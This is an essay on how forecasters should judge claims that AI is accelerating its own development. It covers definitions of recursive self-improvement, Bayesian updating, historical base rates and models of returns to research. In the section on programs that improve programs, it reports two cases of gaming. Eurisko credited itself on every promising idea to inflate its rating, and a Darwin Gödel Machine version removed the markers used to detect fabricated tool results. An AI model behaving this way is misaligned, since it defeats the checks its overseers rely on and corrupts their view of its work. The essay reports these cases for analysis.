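# How forecasters should update when AI systems help build better AI systems

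## What is being forecast

Forecasts of AI progress estimate how capable AI systems will be at some later date, and most start by extending a measured trend. For most of the field's history, people did all the work behind that trend, including coming up with ideas, writing code and running experiments. AI systems now do part of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. People at Anthropic still decide which problems matter and which results to trust.

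When AI systems help build better AI systems, they create a feedback loop, which may be weak or strong. A forecaster has to decide how far this loop should shift expectations based on years when people developed AI without its help. Reports of faster progress aren't enough to decide this, because quite different futures could follow from the same reports.

### Three futures that start alike

In a fading acceleration, growth speeds up for a time, then either returns to its earlier pace or falls to a plateau well below the earlier trend. In lasting faster growth, the growth rate settles at a higher, steady level. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the growth rate keeps rising even if human labour, computing power and every other outside input stay fixed.

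A hypothetical capability index has risen 10 points a year for a long time, then rises 20 points in one year. The table shows its total rise since the change began.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, for comparison | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Fading, back to the earlier pace | 20 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| Fading, down to a plateau | 20 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| Lasting faster growth | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
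| Self-sustaining acceleration | 20 | 48 | 87 | 142 |

The lower four rows are indistinguishable after one year, and after two, measurement error could still hide the differences between them. Their shapes diverge later. The first fading curve steepens, then bends back until it runs parallel to the old line, 15 points above it. The plateau goes flat, and by year four the old trend would have overtaken it. Lasting faster growth appears as a sharp bend followed by a steeper straight line, while the last curve keeps bending.

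But the curve's shape alone wouldn't prove a self-sustaining acceleration. A company that kept adding computing power might produce the same curve with no help from AI, which is why the definition holds outside inputs fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) base their analysis on this definition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They add that the condition can hold at one moment and lapse later, which produces what they call a growth spurt. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The bottom row of the table is not an explosion in this sense, because its yearly gain grows by 40% each year and is finite at every date.

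Forecasters do split in this way over real data. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post about faster growth on one of the measures described below, predicted that the acceleration would fade and growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It expected this because reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success) would by then make up a sizeable fraction of spending on computation. Anthropic grants that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, but thinks a stall is unlikely, partly because no curve it can measure has bent so far. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

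### The senses of "recursive self-improvement"

Many writers call all of this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a term that doesn't distinguish between the three futures. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited RSI with part of his laboratory's recent progress, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) reports. He gave no figures and said that Google would keep human supervision. Earlier that month CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) treated RSI as a possible future development, in which AI systems can build more powerful versions of themselves without human intervention. The two reports seem to conflict over whether RSI has started because the term means something different in each.

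METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, has published a note by two of its researchers, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, comparing definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to the note, everyone agrees that RSI involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong use the term for any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, who also works on AI, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's report, require full autonomy, meaning a system that designs and develops its own successor.

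Even one person may use "recursive self-improvement" in more than one sense. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a catalogue of quotations from 1965 to 2026, Cunningham (2026) quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which AI autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and compounds. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, complain that the vocabulary lumps together fundamentally different ambitions, from a model revising its own answer to a model doing AI research. Wen (2026), in a survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, counts repeated optimisation as recursive improvement only if a system's gains also make it better at producing later gains. Wen finds that some systems manage this in limited settings, but that no study has yet established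 reliably accelerating self-improvement.

The choice of sense can change a forecast from nearly certain to unlikely. If any feedback counts, the event has already happened, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would qualify. Neither of the two stronger senses implies the other. AI could take over every research task and still make slower progress each year because the remaining improvements were harder to find. It is also possible that a constant number of people would keep choosing the research directions while the growth rate rose each year.

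Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR whom Cunningham quotes, distinguishes three grades of full autonomy. A sector reaches "adequacy" when AIs can just barely keep it producing with no humans in it, "parity" when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing all the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise its productivity. Someone who asks for the probability of "fully automated AI research by 2028" could mean adequacy or supremacy, which might be years apart. What AI could do also differs from what companies let it do. Regulation or slow adoption might keep human researchers in their jobs for a while after machines could replace them at equal cost.

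Much of the confusion goes back to an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good that conflates autonomy with explosive growth. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

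Good's argument supports the conclusion that the machine could design a better one. But Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs into a bottleneck. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some scale designs a successor that scores 150, which designs one that scores 175, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200. To get an explosion, Good would need a premise about the size of the steps. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in 2010, which he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether anything like that holds for AI research is an empirical question, and much of the present disagreement is about it.

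### Two yardsticks

Any claim that growth has sped up requires a scale for measuring it, and a single test is a poor scale. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, AI systems master a benchmark (a standard test of some capability) soon after it appears. Researchers then write a harder one, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones, so the trend line ends. Forecasters mostly rely on two measures that try to avoid this problem.

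The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. A statistical fit estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together, so two models can be compared even if they haven't taken all the same tests. The points have no natural unit. A steady trend on the ECI is a constant number of points per year. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which METR used to study the company (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026).

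METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR times human experts on tasks that take from a second to hours, then finds the length at which the model's success rate drops to, say, 50%. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025) gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. Neither figure measures how long the model itself works. A steady trend has a constant doubling time, but it curves sharply upward on a chart with a linear scale, so a reader can easily mistake it for acceleration. Acceleration would mean a shorter doubling time. Anthropic cites a fall from about seven months to about four, which means that the pace, the current growth rate divided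 by the earlier one, was about 1.75.

Since the two scales differ, growth that is steady on one needn't be steady on the other, and the step from one-hour to two-hour tasks needn't be the same size as the step from one week to two. Forecasters who predict "acceleration" therefore have to specify the scale as well as the sense of RSI they mean. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that benchmarks favour problems whose answers a computer can check, which are the problems that developers train models to solve, so rising scores may be weak evidence of progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would require. This objection limits what can be inferred from the scores, but the gains are still real. Cunningham and colleagues allow for something like it in their model, where the "narrow" capabilities useful for improving algorithms can accelerate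 while the "broad" ones that matter to the economy do not.

### Level and growth rate

AI help can raise capability once without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability, doubles every year. Then an AI system finds a flaw in the training code, and fixing it halves the computation needed. Efficiency quadruples that year, then goes back to doubling each year, so the developer stays one year ahead of the old trend.

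Anyone who measured only the year of the repair would correctly report that progress had doubled in speed that year. For growth to stay faster, AI would have to keep finding such repairs without slowing down as the easy ones ran out. Even a permanent doubling of research effort may not be enough, because if each further improvement is harder to find than the last, growth drifts back towards its old rate, though the level stays higher than it would have been.

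Readers of the record already disagree over this distinction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who looks only at publicly released models can see a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He argues that this reading no longer fits once the company's unreleased models are included. The dispute depends on a few recent data points, some of which come from models the public cannot use.

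### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. For comparing hypotheses the convenient version uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times as probable one hypothesis was as the other before the observation. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the observation is under the first hypothesis as under the second.

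Suppose one in ten apple trees in an orchard has root rot, so the odds that a given tree has it are 1 to 9. Leaves turn yellow early on 60% of trees with rot and 20% of sound trees, so early yellowing has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3. A grower who finds a tree with early yellowing multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 3 and gets 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Early yellowing is good evidence of rot, but the tree is still probably sound because rot is rare in the orchard.

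After a dry summer, the leaves might turn early on 60% of the sound trees too. The ratio would then be 1, and yellow leaves would be no evidence about whether a tree is sound, however striking they looked. When the ratio is 3, the grower should multiply by it only once, even if a neighbour points out the same leaves.

Prior odds of zero stay at zero, whatever evidence arrives. According to Gizmodo, the Bayesian I. J. Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could still learn from new data.

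The rule works for any number of hypotheses, so it applies to the whole table of futures. A year of doubled growth is strong evidence against the old trend. Between any two futures in which growth has sped up, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, because both predict it. A forecaster has to separate those futures using their prior odds and other kinds of evidence.

### Late 2026

By November 2026 few people disputed that AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI speeds up the work but found it "hard to say exactly how much". Recursive self-improvement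 had therefore arrived in the loosest sense, but not in the strictest, because human researchers still directed the work. The Indian Express, however, quotes METR on signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It was unclear whether recursive self-improvement had arrived in the middle sense, which requires feedback strong enough to keep growth accelerating. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September had put the feedback below that strength but rising.

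## Base rates from earlier claims and earlier feedback loops

Forecasters often take the prior odds in Bayes' rule from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a stated class of comparable past cases. A meteorologist, for example, can get a base rate for rain in November by counting the wet days in past Novembers. Forecasters can't do the same for an AI industry that speeds itself up, because there has been only one AI industry and its future is what they are trying to predict. They have to use cases from elsewhere.

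Three kinds of cases look comparable enough to use for base rates: programs that supposedly improved themselves or AI development, technologies that help make their own successors, and accelerating trends that people extrapolated. The base rates are rather different, partly because "success" means something different in each.

### Programs that improve programs

A case here is any system whose makers or admirers claimed that it improved itself or the development of AI. A system succeeds only if its gains expand its capacity to improve and keep doing so over many rounds. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set the first condition in the 2000s, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). The cases below are the well-known ones, so the sample is biased.

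The oldest example is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat of Stanford University developed from AM, an earlier program of his that had stalled. AM, finished in 1976, explored elementary mathematics by modifying and combining concepts, guided by several hundred heuristics (rules of thumb). It started from set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on interviews with Lenat, reports that AM's progress slowed after about 200 discoveries. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

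Lenat, in *EURISKO*, blamed the way AM stored its concepts. Each was a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language that expresses elementary mathematics very compactly, so a small change to the code often gave another meaningful concept. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes mostly gave junk. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, found another fault after partly rebuilding the program. The heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers could handle only a few kinds of structure, not including its own output, so AM used it only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program will get stuck unless it can use its new concepts as raw material for further ones.

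Eurisko was supposed to fix this by modifying the heuristics themselves. At first the results were terrible, because many heuristics contained more than a page of code. Lenat split them into smaller labelled parts, cutting the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko began to find useful new heuristics. It also defined new kinds of part itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

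Eurisko's best-known result came in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a fixed budget. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. After some 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won easily. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982. Johnson reports that they then threatened to end the tournaments if it won a third time, so Lenat withdrew. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win because he had weeded out the heuristics he thought were bad every morning.

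Some of this did compound. A general rule from 1981, that the best design is usually nearly but not quite extreme, helped Eurisko adapt to the new rules a year later. But 500 hours of running in elementary mathematics produced no powerful heuristics specific to the subject. Eurisko occasionally improved its own code, mostly by substituting a faster test of equality for a slower one, but many of its other substitutions were useless or introduced bugs. Its changes to the code that controlled its overall operation "always resulted in bugs". One heuristic got nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every promising idea, and Lenat had to put some of the code out of the program's reach. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown admit that getting a program to learn new heuristics was much harder than they had realised.

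Neural architecture search automated the design of neural networks. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to propose designs for others, with the accuracy of each design as the reward. They tried 12,800 designs on 800 graphics processors, and the best had an error rate of 3.65% on a standard image test, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best similar network designed by humans. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that random search did about as well as leading search methods, so much of the credit probably belongs to the people who chose which designs to search among. The gain didn't compound, because a network that is better at classifying images is no better at designing networks. Human researchers came up with the transformer, the design behind today's language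 models, in 2017.

Google's chip-placement system has the structure of a feedback loop, because AI lays out the chips on which Google trains more AI. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* that the system took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and found that older techniques and a commercial tool generally beat it. Google's researchers replied that the attempt left out the pre-training on earlier layouts and used far less computing power. Google also says that the system laid out more blocks in each of three successive generations of its AI chips. Even if Google is right, layout is one step in chip design, and a better layout makes a chip somewhat better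 without speeding up the rest of the work.

AlphaEvolve provides the clearest numbers on how a gain shrinks as it passes through a feedback loop. In this system, a language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reported that the system sped up a kernel (a small program for one basic operation) used to train the company's Gemini models by 23%, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speed-up cuts a kernel's running time by about 19%, so this kernel must have taken up roughly 5% of training time, and even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it did help speed up the training of the models it depends on, but its developers described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle took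 months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to the popular picture of a program rewriting itself. It is a coding agent, a language model with tools and instructions for working on software, and it edits the code of those tools and instructions. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran it for 80 rounds, during which its score on a test of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. A comparison version, in which the original agent made all the edits, gained less, which is evidence of compounding. But the agent never changed the underlying language model, which limited how much it could gain from better tools. One version also used a trick like Eurisko's. When the researchers rewarded it for not making up the results of its tools, it removed the markers they used to detect made-up results.

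None of these five systems achieved sustained success, and sceptics and developers seem to agree that no system has. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that no architecture has ever demonstrated sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes Anthropic saying much the same, though Anthropic added that such systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

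The count of five is much less certain than the count of zero. A program that kept improving itself for years would be hard to overlook, but failed attempts are easy to miss because few people publish them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives four examples of AI partly automating AI research, including a better training algorithm in 2016 and a faster method of multiplying matrices in 2022, and all of them worked. Ord chose them to show that such things are possible, so the list will be short of failures. If many failures are missing, the true number of cases is larger and the base rate is lower.

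### Technologies that help make their successors

Feedback loops are much older than AI. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson described cycles of tools in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. He thought such cycles contribute to ordinary growth, and that occasionally a set of tools happens to meet conditions that especially favour mutual improvement. Machine tools, for example, make the parts of better machine tools. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips, and no one could lay out a modern chip by hand.

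A technology counts as a case if it is a major tool in making its own next generation. A case is a success if it leads to self-sustaining acceleration, so growth that depends on adding researchers doesn't qualify.

Chips are the best-documented case, and they fail this test. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a roughly straight line on the usual logarithmic chart. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) finds that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a staff the size of the one in the early 1970s, working on recent chips, would need about 36 years for a doubling that used to take two.

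Those researchers had far better computers and design software than their predecessors, so the figure already includes the help from the loop. Progress would presumably have been slower without that help, but the difficulty of finding new improvements rose faster than the tools improved. The line stayed straight because research staff grew by about 7% a year. Help from AI may also go partly into making up for harder problems and keeping progress on its old trend, and then only the remainder would appear as acceleration. Reports of AI "speeding up" research tend to obscure this possibility.

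Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort, so chips aren't unusual. They add that studies of software and AI algorithms also find the feedback from past progress too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own. AI doing research adds another feedback loop, and forecasters disagree about how strong it is.

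The human economy as a whole may be an exception. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the growth rate of the world's population had been roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's explanation was a loop in which more people had more ideas and better technology supported more people. The loop could sustain itself because the people having the ideas were part of the growing population. If the economy counts as a technology that helps make its successor, there has been at least one sustained acceleration, although it took most of human history and has since stopped. If the economy is too broad to count as a technology, there have been no successes. I. J. Good's machines that design machines are arguably closer to Kremer's loop than to the chip industry, where the supply of engineers didn't depend on the quality of the chips.

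### Accelerations that people extrapolated

Forecasters can also test expectations of acceleration by checking how earlier ones turned out. Each case here is a published curve with a rising growth rate that its makers extended past their data. The forecast succeeds if the quantity stays close to the curve for most of the forecast period.

The most famous of these curves also describes population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. On their curve, population is inversely proportional to the time left before Friday 13 November 2026, so it doubles each time the remaining time halves and becomes infinite on that date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted a month before the date that the world's population was still finite.

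The curve's failure was visible in the growth rate before it was visible in the total. In 1960 there were about 3 billion people and 67 years to go, so the curve implied 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. The actual figures were about 5.5, 7 and 7.7 billion. For more than thirty years, anyone who looked only at the total could have thought the forecast was doing well. But on a curve of this kind the yearly growth rate is one divided by the years remaining, so it should have doubled from 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1993. Instead it peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and fell to about 1.5% by 1993. The feedback loop had broken at one link, because people with higher incomes were choosing to have fewer children.

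The same kind of curve has now been proposed for AI software. Li and colleagues put illustrative values into the equation, with a starting doubling time of 4.5 months. The curve reaches infinity after 11.5, 16.7 or 19 months, depending on which of three definitions of "doubling time" they use. They say these aren't forecasts. In a version where improvements arrive at random, they show that uncertainty about the remaining time stays the same fraction of that time right up to the end, even for someone who knows every parameter exactly.

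Ord defends hyperbolic models against the complaint that nothing becomes infinite. He doubts that anyone in the field literally expects infinite growth. Like the exponential start of an S-curve, a hyperbola can fit well until some limit takes over. It would stop fitting sooner than an exponential, but perhaps only after capability had risen by many orders of magnitude. This is a reasonable defence of using the curve to describe a process for a limited time, but it doesn't help predict how long the fit will last.

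Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake, inferring a general stall from trouble with one method. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and a year later OpenAI released GPT-4. In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the leading laboratories were getting disappointing returns from ever larger models. The next month OpenAI announced o3, which made large gains by reasoning at length before answering. Marcus was mostly writing about reliability and reasoning, though, and those complaints held up longer than his title did. The 2024 reports may well have been right about the method they described. Population forecasters who trusted the hyperbola made a similar inference in the other direction when they assumed that the one mechanism behind past growth would keep working.

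Some predictions of a stall came true. In 1984, Roger Schank and Drew McDermott warned their fellow AI researchers that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter". Funding and commercial interest collapsed a few years later.

These stories are a poor basis for a base rate because people retell forecasts that failed in entertaining ways, while an acceleration that continued as predicted seems unremarkable afterwards. The unreported cases of self-improving programs are mostly failures, but the unreported cases here could easily be successes. The stories do give some reason to distrust confident forecasts of a departure from trend in either direction, and to watch the growth rate more closely than the level.

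### From a count to a probability

With no successes in five cases, the simplest estimate of the chance of success next time is 0/5, or zero, which no later evidence could change. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this problem. If something has happened *s* times in *n* comparable cases, the probability that it happens in the next one is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace assumed that every underlying frequency from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any cases came in. The formula gives the expected frequency after updating on the cases.

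For the five systems from Eurisko to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rule gives (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14%. But these are only the famous ones. A forecaster who added four decades of evolutionary programs, automatic tuning tools and agents that train on their own output might easily reach 50 cases, and with no successes among them the estimate drops to 1/52, about 2%. The other kinds of case widen the range further. The table's count of ten technologies is a made-up round number, since almost any technology could be on the list.

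| What the forecaster counts | Cases | Successes | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five famous self-improving systems | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| A wider list of such systems | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| Ten technologies that help make their successors | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| The same ten and the human economy | 11 | 1 | 15% |
| Von Foerster's curve alone | 1 | 0 | 33% |

This is the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the arithmetic can't determine which class is right. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu covers 1,250 papers on self-improvement, and a forecaster who counted each as a failed attempt could get an estimate below 0.1%. That would be silly, because most of those papers never attempted sustained improvement, but recognising this takes judgement that isn't part of the formula.

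The figures from small classes also depend heavily on Laplace's starting assumption, which gives 50% when there are no cases. Most of the 33% in the bottom row comes from that assumption. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to frequencies near 0 and 1. Its formula, (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1), would lower the figure for the five famous systems from 14% to 8%.

Part of the disagreement between 14% and 2% goes away if the forecasters estimate the chance over a period of time, because a forecaster who counts more past systems should also expect more new ones. On Laplace's assumptions, after no successes in *n* cases, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Four of the five famous systems appeared in the last ten years. At that rate there would be two more in the next five years, which gives a chance of 2/8, or 25%. If the 50 systems on the wider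 list are spread over time in the same way, there would be 20 more, which gives 20/71, or 28%.

A quarter is too high a prior for self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation counts it as a success if any one system keeps compounding, even in a narrow area such as repairing software. Much more would have to go right for AI capabilities as a whole to accelerate with outside inputs fixed. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, although many of them use similar language models and would probably run into the same limits. A prior between a few per cent and the low teens seems easier to defend, but that range is wide. A prior of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and 14% is about 1 to 6, so a forecaster who starts at 2% needs evidence about eight times as strong to reach the same conclusion as one who starts at 14%.

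### Whether any of these cases is close enough

The main objection to relying on these past cases is that none of them automated research itself. Chip-design software took over particular tasks while people decided what to build, and AlphaEvolve needed people to pick the problems and write the tests. If AI could do all of the research, better AI would in effect mean more researchers. Ord explains that recent models make this assumption by setting the amount of AI labour equal to the available computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency. The chip figures can support the objection too, because progress there depended on hiring 18 times as many people, and a company that could run more copies of a model wouldn't have to hire them.

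*[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises a bolder version of this argument, which Yudkowsky made in 2008. If a process can make significant progress in developing other processes and someone applies it to itself, he argued, its progress should either level off or explode, and is extremely unlikely to stay steady at a human pace. On this view, the steady growth of the chip industry is weak evidence about how such a process would behave, because people were setting the industry's pace. The argument doesn't establish which outcome is more likely, though Eurisko, the early system that came closest to working on itself, levelled off.

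The more modest objection can also be answered. The difficulty that Bloom and colleagues measured is a property of the problems, so it wouldn't disappear if a machine did the work. AI also hadn't taken over research by late 2026, so the situation resembled the earlier cases more than it would under full automation. And novelty is a weaker reason to dismiss those cases than it sounds, since each was new in some respect when it happened. Eurisko, for example, was new because it could revise its own heuristics, which was supposed to prevent another stall.

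The objection should reduce the weight of the base rate, and a forecaster can do this explicitly. Suppose the base rate from the ten technologies is 8%, and the forecaster would have said 30% without it. If there is a 50% chance that the past cases apply to AI research, the two figures get equal weight and the forecast is 19%. If the chance is 25%, the forecast is about 25%. The forecaster could keep the full 30% only if certain that the past cases were irrelevant.

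## How AI help feeds back into the growth rate

A forecaster who gives past cases only partial weight usually bases the rest of the estimate on a model of the feedback loop. Most such models adapt economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research drives growth. The ratio of its two main parameters determines whether progress would slow down or speed up once AI did all the research.

### The research equation

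In Jones's model, the number of new ideas depends on how much effort goes into finding them and on how far the field has already come:

new ideas = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is research effort, and "new ideas" means the amount added to *A* in a year. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to extra effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers add twice as much, while a value below 1 means that they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

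growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β

If β is 1 and the research staff stays the same size, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. The chip industry avoided this slowdown by hiring many more researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI researcher, so *E* doubles too. Each doubling multiplies the top of the fraction by 2^λ and the bottom by 2^β. The growth rate falls if λ is smaller than β, stays the same if they are equal, and rises if λ is larger.

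Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The threshold is r = 1, above which successive doublings take less time. If β is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is about 1.23 times as long at r = 0.7 and 0.76 times at r = 1.4. The table shows the doubling times in months, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

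| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 12 | 5.2 |
| Tenth | 78 | 12 | 1.0 |
| First ten together | 363 | 120 | 46 |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 30 years in the left-hand column and less than four in the right-hand one. There, doubling times shrink so fast that even infinitely many doublings would take just under 50 months in total, at which point efficiency would in theory be infinite.

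The model breaks down as it approaches this infinity. The twentieth doubling would take less than two days and the thirtieth less than three hours, and no laboratory could train and test a new system that quickly. According to Li and colleagues, a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, uses the same equation and interprets the infinity the same way. Li and colleagues also prove that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it removes the infinity. Progress would still accelerate. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the total number of doublings so far would eventually double about every six months.

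The value of r determines what happens to growth after full automation, but it doesn't limit the size of the jump when automation arrives. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every year, λ is 0.7 and β is 1. If automation then multiplies research effort by ten overnight, growth becomes about five times as fast. Since r is below 1, growth slows with each doubling and returns to its old pace after nearly eight doublings, which take a little under four years. The old trend would have produced fewer than four doublings in that time.

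### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate r from years when people did the work. If efficiency grew at a steady rate in those years, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every six months and effort doubles every twelve, r is 2.

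Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected doubling times for efficiency from several fields. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Rougher estimates over shorter periods gave four to six months for translation, four months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, one analysis estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months. Another estimated that running costs halved every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers,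 which puts r above 1.

The value of r depends a good deal on which of these figures we use. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every ten months. With staff growing at that rate, r is 1.2 if efficiency doubles every eight months, 1.6 if it doubles every six months and 2.7 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates and adds a new one. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data from computer vision, while Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for language models and computer vision. Chan and colleagues build on Ho and Whitfill's work and use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01.

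| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI software | 1.39 | see below |
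| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The working paper by Chan and colleagues also cites a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09, which Li and colleagues attribute only to "one estimate". The interval matches Ho and Whitfill's figure for computer vision, which is centred on 1.26, so it probably isn't the range around 1.39.

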